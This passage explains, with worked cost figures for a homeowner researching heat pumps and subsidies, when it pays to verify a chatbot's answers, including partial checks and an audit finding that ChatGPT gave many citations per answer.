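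A single error rate can hide large differences between questions. Suppose that 80% of the homeowner's questions are about how heat pumps work, with a 1% error rate, and 20% are about this year's subsidies, with a 21% error rate. The overall rate is still 5%, and checking every answer still saves $6 per answer. But checking only the subsidy answers saves $38 on each, or $7.60 per answer averaged over all the questions. The people in Yazan and colleagues' study who checked every question or none didn't distinguish between questions in this way.

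Few real checks catch every error. If the phone call caught only 60% of errors, checking at the 5% error rate would save $2 per answer instead of $6. Opening the link the chatbot provided might catch a misquoted amount, but not a planted claim or an omission.

Checking every link can also cost more than it saves. In *Sources of Truth*, the audit of mental health information, ChatGPT gave an average of 27 citations per answer, and 37 when the question ended by asking for sources. At $20 an hour, spending one minute on each of 27 pages would cost $9, so checking would save the homeowner money only if the error rate were above 4.5%. The homeowner can spend less by looking up only the one or two claims that would change the decision, such as the closing date, on the official scheme page. For a choice as expensive as a heat pump, the homeowner should also ask an independent adviser what the answer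 has left out.
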